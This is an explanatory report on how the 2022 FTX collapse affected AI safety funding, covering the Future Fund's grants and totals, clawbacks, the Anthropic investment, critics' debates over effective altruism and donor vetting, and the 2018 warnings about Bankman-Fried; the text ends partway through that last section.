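# How the FTX Collapse Brought Scrutiny to AI Safety Funding and Donor Vetting

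## What happened in November 2022, and how much AI safety money came from FTX?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a company that holds customers' money and digital coins and lets them trade between the two. Sam Bankman-Fried founded it in 2019, and it went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. In the nine months before the bankruptcy, its charitable arm had become a large source of grants for AI safety, the field that works to prevent harm from advanced AI systems. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, a company that builds such systems. After the collapse, charities, researchers and Anthropic had to explain why they had taken the money, and people began to argue about how recipients should vet their funders.

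### The exchange and the fraud

Bankman-Fried controlled both Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm he started in November 2017, and FTX, an exchange that took deposits from the public. FTX grew into the world's second-largest crypto exchange, with a peak valuation of $32 billion, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*. Deposits at FTX belonged to its customers, and Alameda had no right to them. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* reports that three of Bankman-Fried's closest deputies testified that he had directed them to drain those deposits to cover shortfalls at Alameda. An appeals court found that he also spent customers' money on real estate, political contributions and investments while telling them it was safe, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s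 fraud conviction* (2026).

The end took nine days, which Timelines' *Timeline of FTX collapse*, a wiki chronology, sets out hour by hour. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet. Of $14.6 billion in reported assets, $5.8 billion consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself issued. Alameda's health therefore depended on the market's confidence in FTX, and FTX had lent to Alameda against the same token. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange with a large holding of FTT, announced that Binance would sell it. Customers rushed to withdraw, and by 8 November FTX appeared to have stopped paying them. Binance agreed in outline to buy the exchange and backed out a day later. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy and Bankman-Fried resigned. (The wiki carries a notice that money from FTX's charitable arm paid for some of its other pages, which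 gives some idea of how far the grants had spread.)

In November 2023 a Manhattan jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, and estimated losses of about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reported that the appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon. His lawyers had objected that Kaplan excluded evidence that FTX held enough to cover withdrawals. The judges answered that fraud occurs at the moment of deception, even if the deceiver intends to repay the money later. Kaplan had reasoned similarly at sentencing, when he gave no credit for the chance that some customers and investors would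 recover money.

### Why an effective altruist paid for AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can using reasoning and evidence, and many pledge much of their wealth to that end. Its doctrine of "earning to give" encourages young people to take highly paid jobs so they can donate more. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reports that Bankman-Fried often told journalists he had gone into finance, and later crypto, for this reason.

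If people who might live in the far future matter as much as people alive now, an event that ended humanity would be worse than almost any present misfortune, because it would also prevent every later life. Many effective altruists think that advanced AI could cause such an event. Few donors were paying to prevent it. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from EA sources in 2019. On these premises, an extra dollar for AI safety slightly reduces an enormous risk, and it achieves more than it would if the field were already well funded.

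The premises are open to dispute. Kahn calls the catastrophes speculative, and he reports the charge that this style of reasoning excuses present harm for the sake of a good future. William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, rejected that charge in the days after the collapse and pointed to passages where he had argued against excusing harm this way. Still, Fortune (2022) observed that a fair number of researchers at the leading AI labs, and many of the technology billionaires who financed those labs, believed AI might be this important. Donors and recipients often knew one another and held similar views.

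### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried's main philanthropic body, launched the FTX Future Fund in late February 2022 to support projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its launch post, the fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its list of funding areas included the safe development of AI, pandemic prevention, economic growth, relations between great powers and effective altruism itself. Bankman-Fried supplied most of the foundation's money, and three senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also made major contributions. Ellison and Singh later pleaded guilty in the fraud case.

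Nick Beckstead ran the fund. He had previously worked at the largest giver to AI safety, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill made up the rest of the launch team, and Avital Balwit joined within months. MacAskill's exact role is a little unclear, because the launch post lists him as a team member while Kahn describes him as an adviser.

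The FTX Future Fund gave out money in three ways, according to *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). Staff picked 25 grants and investments themselves, worth about $73 million. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69, for about $27 million. The team's favourite method was regranting, in which the fund gave outsiders budgets to make grants because it believed large funders often miss the best opportunities. A pilot of about 20 regrantors grew in early April to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. The fund started with a presumption in favour of each grant they recommended, screened it for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. It paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants.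 By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, although more than half of the regrantors had yet to make any.

Regranting, the fund's quickest and most delegated channel, played a larger role in AI than in the fund as a whole. It accounted for 60 of the 76 grants the fund classed under artificial intelligence and $11 million of their $20 million total, but less than a quarter of the fund's overall spending. The largest AI grant was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 went to university students for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety.

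The whole Future Fund team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy filing, according to Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in an open letter that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They condemned any deception FTX's leaders may have committed, and warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. They did not discuss what anyone had known earlier. Readers raised that at once in the comments beneath the letter, where people who had left Alameda in 2018 described their own misgivings.

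### Adding up the money

Published totals for the fund's giving range from about $100 million to $210 million. The fund's June update and Kahn's article each give a figure, as do ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a crypto news item that summarises the fund's own published information, and *Future Fund*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

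| Date of the figure | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | about $132 million | 262 grants and investments by all three routes | Beckstead and colleagues |
| 1 September 2022 | $160 million | grants awarded | Kahn |
| 1 September 2022 | over $210 million | over $160 million credited to staff, plus over $50 million to regrantors | ChainCatcher |
| Whole life of the fund | around $100 million | grants made | EA Forum |

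Much of the difference between the figures comes from their dates. The June update listed about $25 million more in grants as likely soon, which would bring its $132 million total to $157 million, close to the September figure of $160 million. This suggests that the $160 million already includes the regrants and that ChainCatcher counted them twice. For ChainCatcher to be right, grants by staff and through the open call would have had to rise from about $100 million to $160 million over the summer, while the open call was closed. That is possible but seems less likely. The wiki's figure is lower than even the June total and looks like a loose rounding.

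These sums don't measure what recipients received. The fund pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research and statistics website, whose trustees turned the offer down after looking into it. Its director told Kahn that no money had arrived or ever would.

McAleese used the fund's grants database to estimate that it granted about $32 million for AI safety alone between February and August 2022. He warns that this may be too high if many of the grants went unpaid. It may also be too low, since it covers only the Future Fund and leaves out everything after 1 August. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* reports that Bankman-Fried gave $6.5 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, a US research nonprofit. No AI grant in the fund's June figures was that large, so some or all of this money came later, in several parts or from another of his entities. About $30 million is a fair working figure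 for AI safety grants, give or take several million. McAleese estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in the whole of 2023, a pace similar to the one the Future Fund had reached within half a year of opening.

The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) gave a much larger figure, reporting that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had spent more than $530 million on addressing the dangers of AI. About $500 million of that bought shares in Anthropic. Whether the investment counts as AI safety funding depends on how one views Anthropic, which does safety research but also builds the kind of powerful system that worries safety researchers. Fortune described Bankman-Fried as a backer both of projects to create very powerful AI and of projects to make it safe.

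### Paid grants, promised grants and shares

Recipients who already had their money faced the possibility of a clawback. In a bankruptcy, court-supervised managers gather what the company owned, known as the estate, to repay the people it owes. If the company gave money away while it was insolvent, or as part of a fraud, they can ask the court to order its return, and a recipient who knew nothing of the fraud may still have to pay. A charity could owe money it had already spent on salaries. Gifts made in the three months before the filing were especially at risk, and McAleese notes that recipients had to return many of them. FTX's new managers also looked into the money that went to the Center for AI Safety.

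Recipients who had been promised money but not yet paid faced a gap in the next year's budget. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family foundation in February 2022. In November it learned that the instalments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold. A researcher living on a single regrant might have to look for another job if the money didn't arrive.

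Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million Series B in April 2022 and got shares in return. When FTX failed, Anthropic kept the cash and the shares passed to the FTX estate, which could sell them. The sale price later did much to change opinions of the deal. The Future Fund held a few small stakes of its own, such as $1 million in the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, which is why its totals are given as "grants and investments".

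Much of the later criticism concerned donor vetting, or due diligence, which is the checking a recipient does on a donor or investor before accepting money. The simplest checks concern legal identity. A research office at the University of California, Irvine commented on the Future Fund's launch post that it had been unable to confirm the FTX Foundation's status as a US charity. Other checks concern conduct, which a recipient can ask former colleagues about. The hardest thing to check is whether the fortune is real and honestly obtained. For that, a charity would have needed accounts that FTX did not publish and perhaps did not have. John J. Ray III, who took over the bankrupt company, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". A recipient could therefore have done the ordinary paperwork carefully and learned nothing about the fraud, though it could more easily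 have looked into Bankman-Fried's character.

Critics came to question four decisions in particular:

- taking the grants, when the donor's fortune was new and came from a thinly regulated industry;
- vouching for Bankman-Fried, whose public goodwill owed something, as MacAskill himself conceded, to the ideas of effective altruism;
- running his fund, which put well-known members of the movement in charge of giving away his money;
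- selling him a large block of shares in Anthropic.

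## Which funding decisions did journalists and critics single out?

By Monday 14 November 2022, three days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, several news organisations had published articles about Bankman-Fried's giving. Over the next few months, reporters and critics asked whether anyone had vetted him, whether his advisers had funded groups they had ties to, whether AI safety and related causes relied on too few donors, and whether the ideas behind the giving had encouraged the fraud. They often disagreed about the answers. Three years later, a White House adviser used the FTX link against the whole field.

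### The first week

Kulish (2022), in *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*, described a lunch about ten years earlier at which Bankman-Fried, then a student, told MacAskill he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested he could do more good by earning large sums and giving most of them away. Kulish called the scandal a significant setback for a young movement that was already arguing about its growth and focus. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald also carried the article, and the print version, *Collapse of FTX Strikes A Philanthropy Movement* (2022), ran on page B1 of The New York Times. The career advice is a weak reason to blame MacAskill, since he could hardly have known what one student would do a decade later, but it does help explain why reporters treated the fraud as the movement's problem as well as FTX's.

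Gamboa (2022) reported for the Associated Press that the FTX Foundation and related nonprofits said they had donated $190 million, and that the bankruptcy left their further giving in doubt.

In Fortune the same day, Kahn asked whether anyone had vetted Bankman-Fried. Some observers told him the movement should have avoided anyone whose money came mainly from crypto, because the industry had little regulation and a long record of fraud. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the crypto trading platform BitMEX, had earlier given to EA groups and pledged much of his wealth. US prosecutors indicted him in October 2020 for failing to set up adequate controls against money laundering, and in 2022 he pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $10 million fine. Kerry Vaughan, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism until 2019 and later broke with the movement, said MacAskill had courted Delo, stopped mentioning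 him after the indictment, and went on promoting Bankman-Fried. Vaughan was hostile to the movement, but the case against Delo is on the public record. That case was a reason to vet the next crypto donor more closely, though it didn't indicate what vetting would find, since Delo's offence was lax controls and Bankman-Fried's was taking customers' money.

Kahn also read the accounts of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that promotes the movement. The charity had listed the loss of major donors and damage to its reputation among its main risks. It planned to manage the first with better systems and financial forecasting and the second with more discussion of public relations in staff meetings, but neither measure would have revealed where a donor's money came from.

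When Kahn asked whether the charity regretted seeking crypto donors, its head of communications declined to answer. A crisis communications firm then sent Kahn a statement from the executive director, Max Dalton, who said that if Bankman-Fried had lied to or defrauded customers, he had acted against the movement's principles. Dalton was replying to the charge that effective altruism approves of fraud, and he did not address what checks the charity had made.

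Kahn's article also raised possible conflicts of interest. The Future Fund had granted $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill co-founded, and $15 million to Longview, a philanthropic organisation whose website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Together the grants made up about 18 per cent of the $160 million the fund said it had awarded by September. Neither man replied to Kahn, who did not establish whether either of them took part in the decisions. In a field this small, a funder with any expertise will know most of the applicants, so ties alone don't show that a grant was a bad one. But outsiders had no way to tell whether a grant was made on merit or because of friendship. Quartz reported a related worry from Carla Zoe Cremer, a doctoral student at Oxford, that many of the movement's greatest beneficiaries were other EA organisations and that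 people who received its money might be afraid to criticise it.

A day later, Kahn (2022), in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, described two camps of AI researchers. People in "AI safety" mostly try to stop a future, very powerful system from destroying humanity, while people in "AI ethics" work on harms from existing systems, such as racist software that contributes to wrongful arrests. The split had grown bitter. The camps also differed demographically, since most prominent safety researchers were white men and the ethics camp included more women and people of colour. Kahn expected the scandal to hurt AI safety through the loss of grants and because students might now avoid a field associated with effective altruism. Many in AI ethics would have welcomed that, because they wanted the money and talent spent on present harms. Kahn partly agreed with them. He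 doubted that dangerous AI was close, but he wanted people to prepare in case he was wrong.

### The $530 million tally

The New York Times counted more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed some of the smaller sums, including $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The Future Fund devoted $6 million to safety problems with large language models, such as their use to produce misinformation.

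About 94 per cent of the headline total was the purchase of Anthropic shares, so it is a poor guide to what a typical recipient got. If the remainder went to roughly 70 groups, the average was a little over $400,000, and some of that was only promised. The count of groups did show readers how many might have to return money, and people at several of them told the newspaper anonymously that they feared having to do so. DeepLearning.AI concluded that organisations seeking funds must vet donors carefully, but gave no example of a check that would have exposed FTX.

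### Were the ideas at fault?

Critics had attacked effective altruism's ideas before the collapse, when FTX still appeared solvent to outsiders. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published on 17 October, described the Future Fund as focused on theoretical menaces out of science fiction. It also reported long-standing objections from philosophers and people in philanthropy, who said the movement reflected white Western saviourism and preferred abstract mathematics to structural problems.

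The fullest version after the collapse came on 20 November from the philosopher Émile Torres. Torres (2022), in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, argued that the fraud was the kind of harm to expect from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. The target was a strong version that Torres calls radical longtermism, and the argument runs as follows:

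1. The future could contain an enormous number of happy people, most of them digital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated 10<sup>58</sup>.
2. If what matters is the total amount of happiness, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than any benefit to people alive now.
3. Someone who accepts this may neglect present suffering, and may also come to see serious harm as a price worth paying.

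Torres borrowed an example from Olle Häggström, a writer broadly sympathetic to longtermism, to show how far the third step could go. Suppose a president learns that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. One millionth of 10<sup>58</sup> lives is 10<sup>52</sup>, far more than Germany's population of about 80 million, so the arithmetic favours a nuclear attack on Germany, which would be a much greater harm than fraud for charity.

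Torres tied the argument to FTX through two men. Bankman-Fried had told an interviewer that he was never interested in helping the global poor and was fully committed to longtermism. Beckstead, whom he chose to run the Future Fund, had argued in his doctoral thesis that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. These statements are good evidence of what the two men believed, but they don't show that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way when he took the deposits. Torres wrote only that longtermism "may have" led him to think a little fraud acceptable, while Vice called longtermism the ideology that led to the collapse.

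MacAskill and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers who co-founded the movement, had already rejected this kind of reasoning. Kahn pointed out that, in the passages MacAskill cited in their defence, the case against doing harm for a good cause rested partly on the damage bad publicity would do to the cause. This reason offers much less protection against someone who expects to keep the harm secret. Moskovitz, whose foundation was the largest funder of AI safety, wrote that the movement had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him a convenient way to rationalise it, and that both were bad.

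Some critics thought the argument about fraud was a distraction. An Oxford University Press blog post about a collection of critical essays, *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, complained that the debate over FTX had barely touched the main objection. On this view, effective altruism would cover up injustices built into capitalism and hinder the activists who fight them even if Bankman-Fried had been honest. The New Republic suggested that the rethinking of the movement might be the one good thing to come out of the affair.

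Timnit Gebru's criticism also goes well beyond FTX. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when, according to Time, she lost her job after refusing to remove her name from a paper on biases in language models (she says Google fired her; Google says she resigned). She later approached Torres about writing a paper together. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation between them, she said her main interest was the connection between eugenics and the movement to build machines with general intelligence. Because the same people and institutions kept turning up under several ideological labels, the two writers coined the acronym TESCREAL for the whole family, which includes effective altruism and longtermism. Bostrom, for example, helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.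 Better donor vetting would not answer their criticism, because they object to the goals the money pays for.

Matthews (2022), in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (Vox, 12 December), put more of the blame on the movement's habits. He called its culture "deeply immature and myopic" and wanted it to copy the more cautious practices of older philanthropies. *Reflections on Vox’s “How effective altruism let SBF happen”*, a reply on a forum for effective altruists, partly agreed, saying that some scepticism about established institutions was healthy but that too much could produce something like FTX's complete lack of oversight.

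### Too few donors, and too few people deciding

Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) showed most clearly how much the movement depended on Bankman-Fried. People had expected the Future Fund to supply as much as 40 per cent of the movement's longtermist grants in 2022, a share that covers pandemic preparedness and other causes as well as AI. The article also credits the fund with more than $190 million in donations, but Gamboa reported that sum for the whole foundation and its related nonprofits, which fits better with the fund's own figure of $160 million.

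*What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) quotes a warning from before the bankruptcy that if Bankman-Fried were ever involved in a legal or ethical scandal, the movement would inevitably suffer too. The writer of that warning didn't need to suspect fraud, only to notice how much the movement depended on one person's reputation. Mounk, a political scientist, later observed that the damage was so great partly because most of the movement's core institutions had come to rely on Bankman-Fried's money and many of its leading thinkers were his friends.

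Cremer built a larger case on this. She posted ideas for structural reform on 12 November, the day after the bankruptcy, according to the reading list for the podcast episode *Can effective altruism be redeemed?* In a long essay the following January, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) described spending an hour in MacAskill's office in February 2022, nine months before the collapse, proposing ways to limit the power of a few leaders and donors. She suggested reporting conflicts of interest, raising money from donors outside the movement, rewarding whistleblowers and people who disagreed with leaders, and giving members a democratic say over grants. MacAskill told her that opinion among the leadership was quite diverse. As far as she could see, none of her proposals were adopted.

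Her evidence was mostly first-hand. She had flown to Oxford in 2018 to interview for a job at Alameda, but disliked the atmosphere and gave up the idea within a day. When she and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote a paper criticising the study of existential risk, some effective altruists urged them not to publish it in case their institutions lost donations. About a dozen others thanked her in private, and one wrote that about ten people controlled nearly all the movement's resources. She had also seen a leaked draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism that scored people by their expected value to the movement, with the highest scores for those who worked on AI or for EA organisations. The person who started the scheme told her the centre had dropped it. Private messages to a known critic are not a fair sample of opinion, but the pressure over her paper bore directly on whether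 people who depended on the money felt free to object.

Cremer blamed effective altruists for refusing to build institutions that would limit the damage from a misjudgement, not for misjudging Bankman-Fried. Unlike Torres, she did not think longtermism or utilitarianism caused the mistake. Her proposal to draw on a wider set of donors would have reduced the damage regardless of what anyone knew, and her proposal to protect whistleblowers might have brought out the misgivings of the people who left Alameda in 2018. Democratic control of grants, which she also proposed, seems less relevant, because it governs where money goes and the trouble was where it came from. Cremer conceded that standard safeguards can fail, noting that Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001, had thorough rules for reporting conflicts of interest and evaded them. GISME's *Is the effective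 altruism movement in trouble?*, an essay hosted by Georgetown University, backed "participatory funding", in which the people a philanthropy affects control it. It also said that a fraudulent crypto firm was far more likely than a robot apocalypse.

Bankman-Fried's family foundation had given Vox's Future Perfect section a grant for a reporting project. A note in Cremer's essay disclosed that the project was on pause.

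Griffes (2023) linked to the essay in a forum thread, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, where effective altruists argued over it. Jan Kulveit objected that investigating takes time and effort, so it is rational to leave most things uninvestigated. Temasek, Sequoia Capital and SoftBank had billions at stake and employed professionals to examine FTX, yet they missed the fraud, and he argued that a typical grant recipient had no reason to expect to do better. Griffes replied that the investors were a poor standard because they had been working in a hot market, where asking too many questions could lose them the deal, while charities faced no such pressure. He added that prominent effective altruists had mentored Bankman-Fried and known his colleagues for years, which gave them a kind of knowledge that an investor could not gather in a few months.

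The two were partly talking about different people. Kulveit's argument is strong for a student with a $10,000 grant or a small nonprofit, but much weaker for the people who advised Bankman-Fried or ran his fund. Kulveit accepted that they might have done better than the investors, at least in judging the individuals involved.

Griffes added that the whole movement rests on the idea that it can figure things out better than established institutions. Another participant, Lukas Gloor, replied that longtermists try to do what those institutions neglect, not to do the institutions' own work better. In a separate comment, Griffes quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who said that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had seen the threat to the fund's own existence and therefore doubted their ability to foresee threats to humanity. Cowen's remark is a fair criticism of the fund's confidence, but it is weak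 evidence about AI, because spotting a fraud by a friend and assessing a technology are different skills.

### The researchers left without money

By spring 2023 reporters had turned to the people who were counting on the grants. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), published by Reuters, describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who began a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022. The Future Fund had awarded him $158,000 to cover fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000, but by November he had received none of it. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding, and when he couldn't, he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day. He told Howcroft that when he first saw the news about FTX, he had not realised it would affect his own funding.

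Howcroft found at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and calculated that university projects had received over $13 million. In February, FTX's new managers had asked people who received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month and had threatened legal action, although their statement did not mention the Future Fund. One American student who had received more than $150,000 was trying to return it. Mark Felger, a lawyer, had heard from about a dozen people with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. Balwit declined to comment, and the other four people who had signed the fund's resignation letter did not respond to Howcroft.

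Institutions varied in how open they were about their FTX grants. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, had won $30,000 towards a retreat through the regranting programme. *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), posted eight days after the bankruptcy, said the institute had declined the money and wanted to be transparent about it. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, found that the University of Toronto was preparing to return a grant of nearly $500,000, while two other Canadian universities would not say what they planned to do.

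### The link returns

Bankman-Fried's trial in autumn 2023 brought the grants back into the news. GZERO Media covered the interest of FTX's new managers in recovering the money given to the Center for AI Safety. After the conviction, the New Statesman (2023) retold Bankman-Fried's path from mathematics student to crypto billionaire.

In November 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and crypto, claimed that a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused public distrust of AI in the United States. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his case and the replies to it. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a small circle of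 donors, including Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

Sacks offered no evidence that the grants caused the gap between the two countries, which could have many causes. If the Future Fund gave about $30 million for AI safety, FTX also accounted for only about 3 per cent of the $1 billion. Weiss-Blatt named Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor. Her narrower point, that a few people pay for much of the field, is better supported and is close to what Inside Philanthropy reported in 2022.

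A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that the foundation supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also expected large benefits from the technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He added that some wealthy people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. Likewise, Bankman-Fried's crimes are evidence about his character and the people who trusted him, but not about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

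Other writers have used the connection to criticize Anthropic. Morris, a critic of effective altruism on Substack, wrote that Bankman-Fried stole money and handed it over to the company. "Handed over" is misleading because the money bought shares. Gizmodo's *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* repeated a Financial Times argument that well-placed investments in AI had since restored the movement's fortunes.

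### Why these decisions and not others

| Decision | Outlet | Date | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising Bankman-Fried to earn money and give it away | New York Times (Kulish) | 14 November 2022 | What does the scandal mean for the movement? |
| Courting crypto donors after the Delo case | Fortune (Kahn) | 14 November 2022 | Did anyone check the donor? |
| Grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview | Fortune (Kahn) | 14 November 2022 | Did advisers fund groups they were tied to? |
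| Paying for AI safety with EA money | Fortune (Kahn) | 15 November 2022 | Will the field suffer along with the movement? |
| Setting up a fund for longtermist causes | Salon (Torres) | 20 November 2022 | Were the ideas at fault? |
| Relying on FTX for up to 40% of longtermist grants | Inside Philanthropy | 21 November 2022 | Were there too few donors? |
| Giving or promising $530 million to AI groups | New York Times | by December 2022 | Who got the money, and must they return it? |
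| Leaving grants and risks to a few leaders | Vox (Cremer) | January 2023 | Why did nothing limit the damage? |
| Promising grants to academics | Reuters (Howcroft) | 6 April 2023 | Who bore the loss? |
| Funding groups that warn about AI | Fortune (Roytburg), on Sacks | November 2025 | Does the money discredit the warnings? |

Most of these decisions were on the public record. The Future Fund had published its grants with names and amounts, and Howcroft worked from archived copies of its website after the site disappeared. Kahn found the ties to Longview on Longview's own website and the crypto holdings of EA charities in their official filings. A less open funder would have been harder to criticise.

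Large sums and famous names also attracted attention. MacAskill had a recent book and a wide audience, and Twitter's lawsuit against Elon Musk had made public MacAskill's text messages trying to interest Musk in buying Twitter with Bankman-Fried. In Kettnaker, Reuters had a victim it could name, with a specific college and a deadline. Small grants to students attracted far less attention. One recipient told Howcroft that hundreds of students probably held between $10,000 and $50,000 each, but this was a guess based on the size of online groups.

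Checks on donors usually leave no evidence that a reporter could find. The refusal by Our World in Data's trustees became public because Max Roser, the organization's director, emailed Kahn. Kahn added the refusal to his article the day after publication and clarified the addition a day later.

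## What did leaders and funders know about Bankman-Fried before the collapse?

Former colleagues of Bankman-Fried say they began warning several leaders of effective altruism in 2018 that he could not be trusted. Most of the public evidence comes from two magazine articles. *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022) appeared in The New Yorker three weeks after the bankruptcy, and *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (Alter, 2023) appeared in TIME the following March. MacAskill gave his own account a year later. Everyone agrees that there was a serious falling-out at Alameda in 2018, but they disagree about what MacAskill heard of it.

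### The falling-out at Alameda

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they planned to donate half the profits. Nearly all the early staff were effective altruists. Within months they were quarrelling with Bankman-Fried over money and records. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at the firm, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades or of how much money it had, while Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades. Early executives also believed he had broken an agreement to leave him with 40 per cent control, and two people with knowledge of the matter said he had registered himself as the sole owner.

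In early April 2018 four executives called Bankman-Fried to a meeting in Berkeley, California. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive and threatened to quit if he refused. In a planning document for the meeting, which only TIME has reported seeing, they accused him of "gross negligence", of "misreporting numbers", of failing to tell investors about poor performance, and of knowingly violating obligations to creditors. They wrote that most employees thought him negligent and unethical, and that the team did not trust him to meet investors alone. They added that Sam "will lie" and "distort the truth for his own gain." Bankman-Fried sat through the meeting in silence and refused the offer the next day. All four executives resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left too.

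The outline is well supported. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, West (2023), who was among those who quit, also says that about half the staff left. Fox Business' *Early Alameda staffers quit after battling Sam Bankman-Fried over risk, compliance concerns* gives similar reasons for the walkout. According to Lewis-Kraus, Bankman-Fried told The Wall Street Journal that people had left because of personal disputes and their own lack of productivity, and that Alameda had later addressed the accounting and risk issues they raised. Saying that Alameda had addressed the issues comes close to conceding that they were real.

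The planning document is the best single piece of evidence because the executives wrote it more than four years before FTX failed, without hindsight. They were also making a case against a man they wanted to remove. The document shows what they believed, but TIME does not report that they sent it to anyone outside the firm, so it doesn't establish what the movement's leaders knew.

People who were there still disagree about whether the dispute concerned ethics or management. In the comments on MacAskill (2024), *Personal reflections on FTX*, one reader said the dispute was over whether to tell investors that Alameda had misplaced $4 million, a story that others traced to Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite*. A participant in the buyout meeting checked its agenda and found no such item. Others replied that people leave for several reasons, and that "management dispute" was too mild a description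 of a founder breaking agreements with his partners. The planning document supports them, because misreporting numbers is a matter of honesty regardless of what happened to the $4 million.

Bouscal remarked that the firm's own capital and its trading capital were "all one pool", which is normally true of a firm that trades on its own account, as another commenter pointed out. The remark sounds like a description of the later FTX fraud, but in April 2018 FTX did not exist and held no customer deposits. The closest thing to a warning about customers comes from an early employee who spoke to Lewis-Kraus. Bankman-Fried had told staff he wanted an exchange partly to list derivatives that let customers make very large bets with little money. The employee considered these derivatives predatory, because over long periods they tend to lose money whatever happens to the underlying coin, and the exchange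 can take the other side of the bet. Bankman-Fried's spokesperson declined to comment on this.

### Who heard about it

TIME names three leaders who received warnings about Bankman-Fried: MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. According to four people with knowledge of the conversations, Mac Aulay and others told the three men about Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, his manoeuvres to own the whole company and his relationships with subordinates. The investigation draws on interviews with seven people and on documents from the period.

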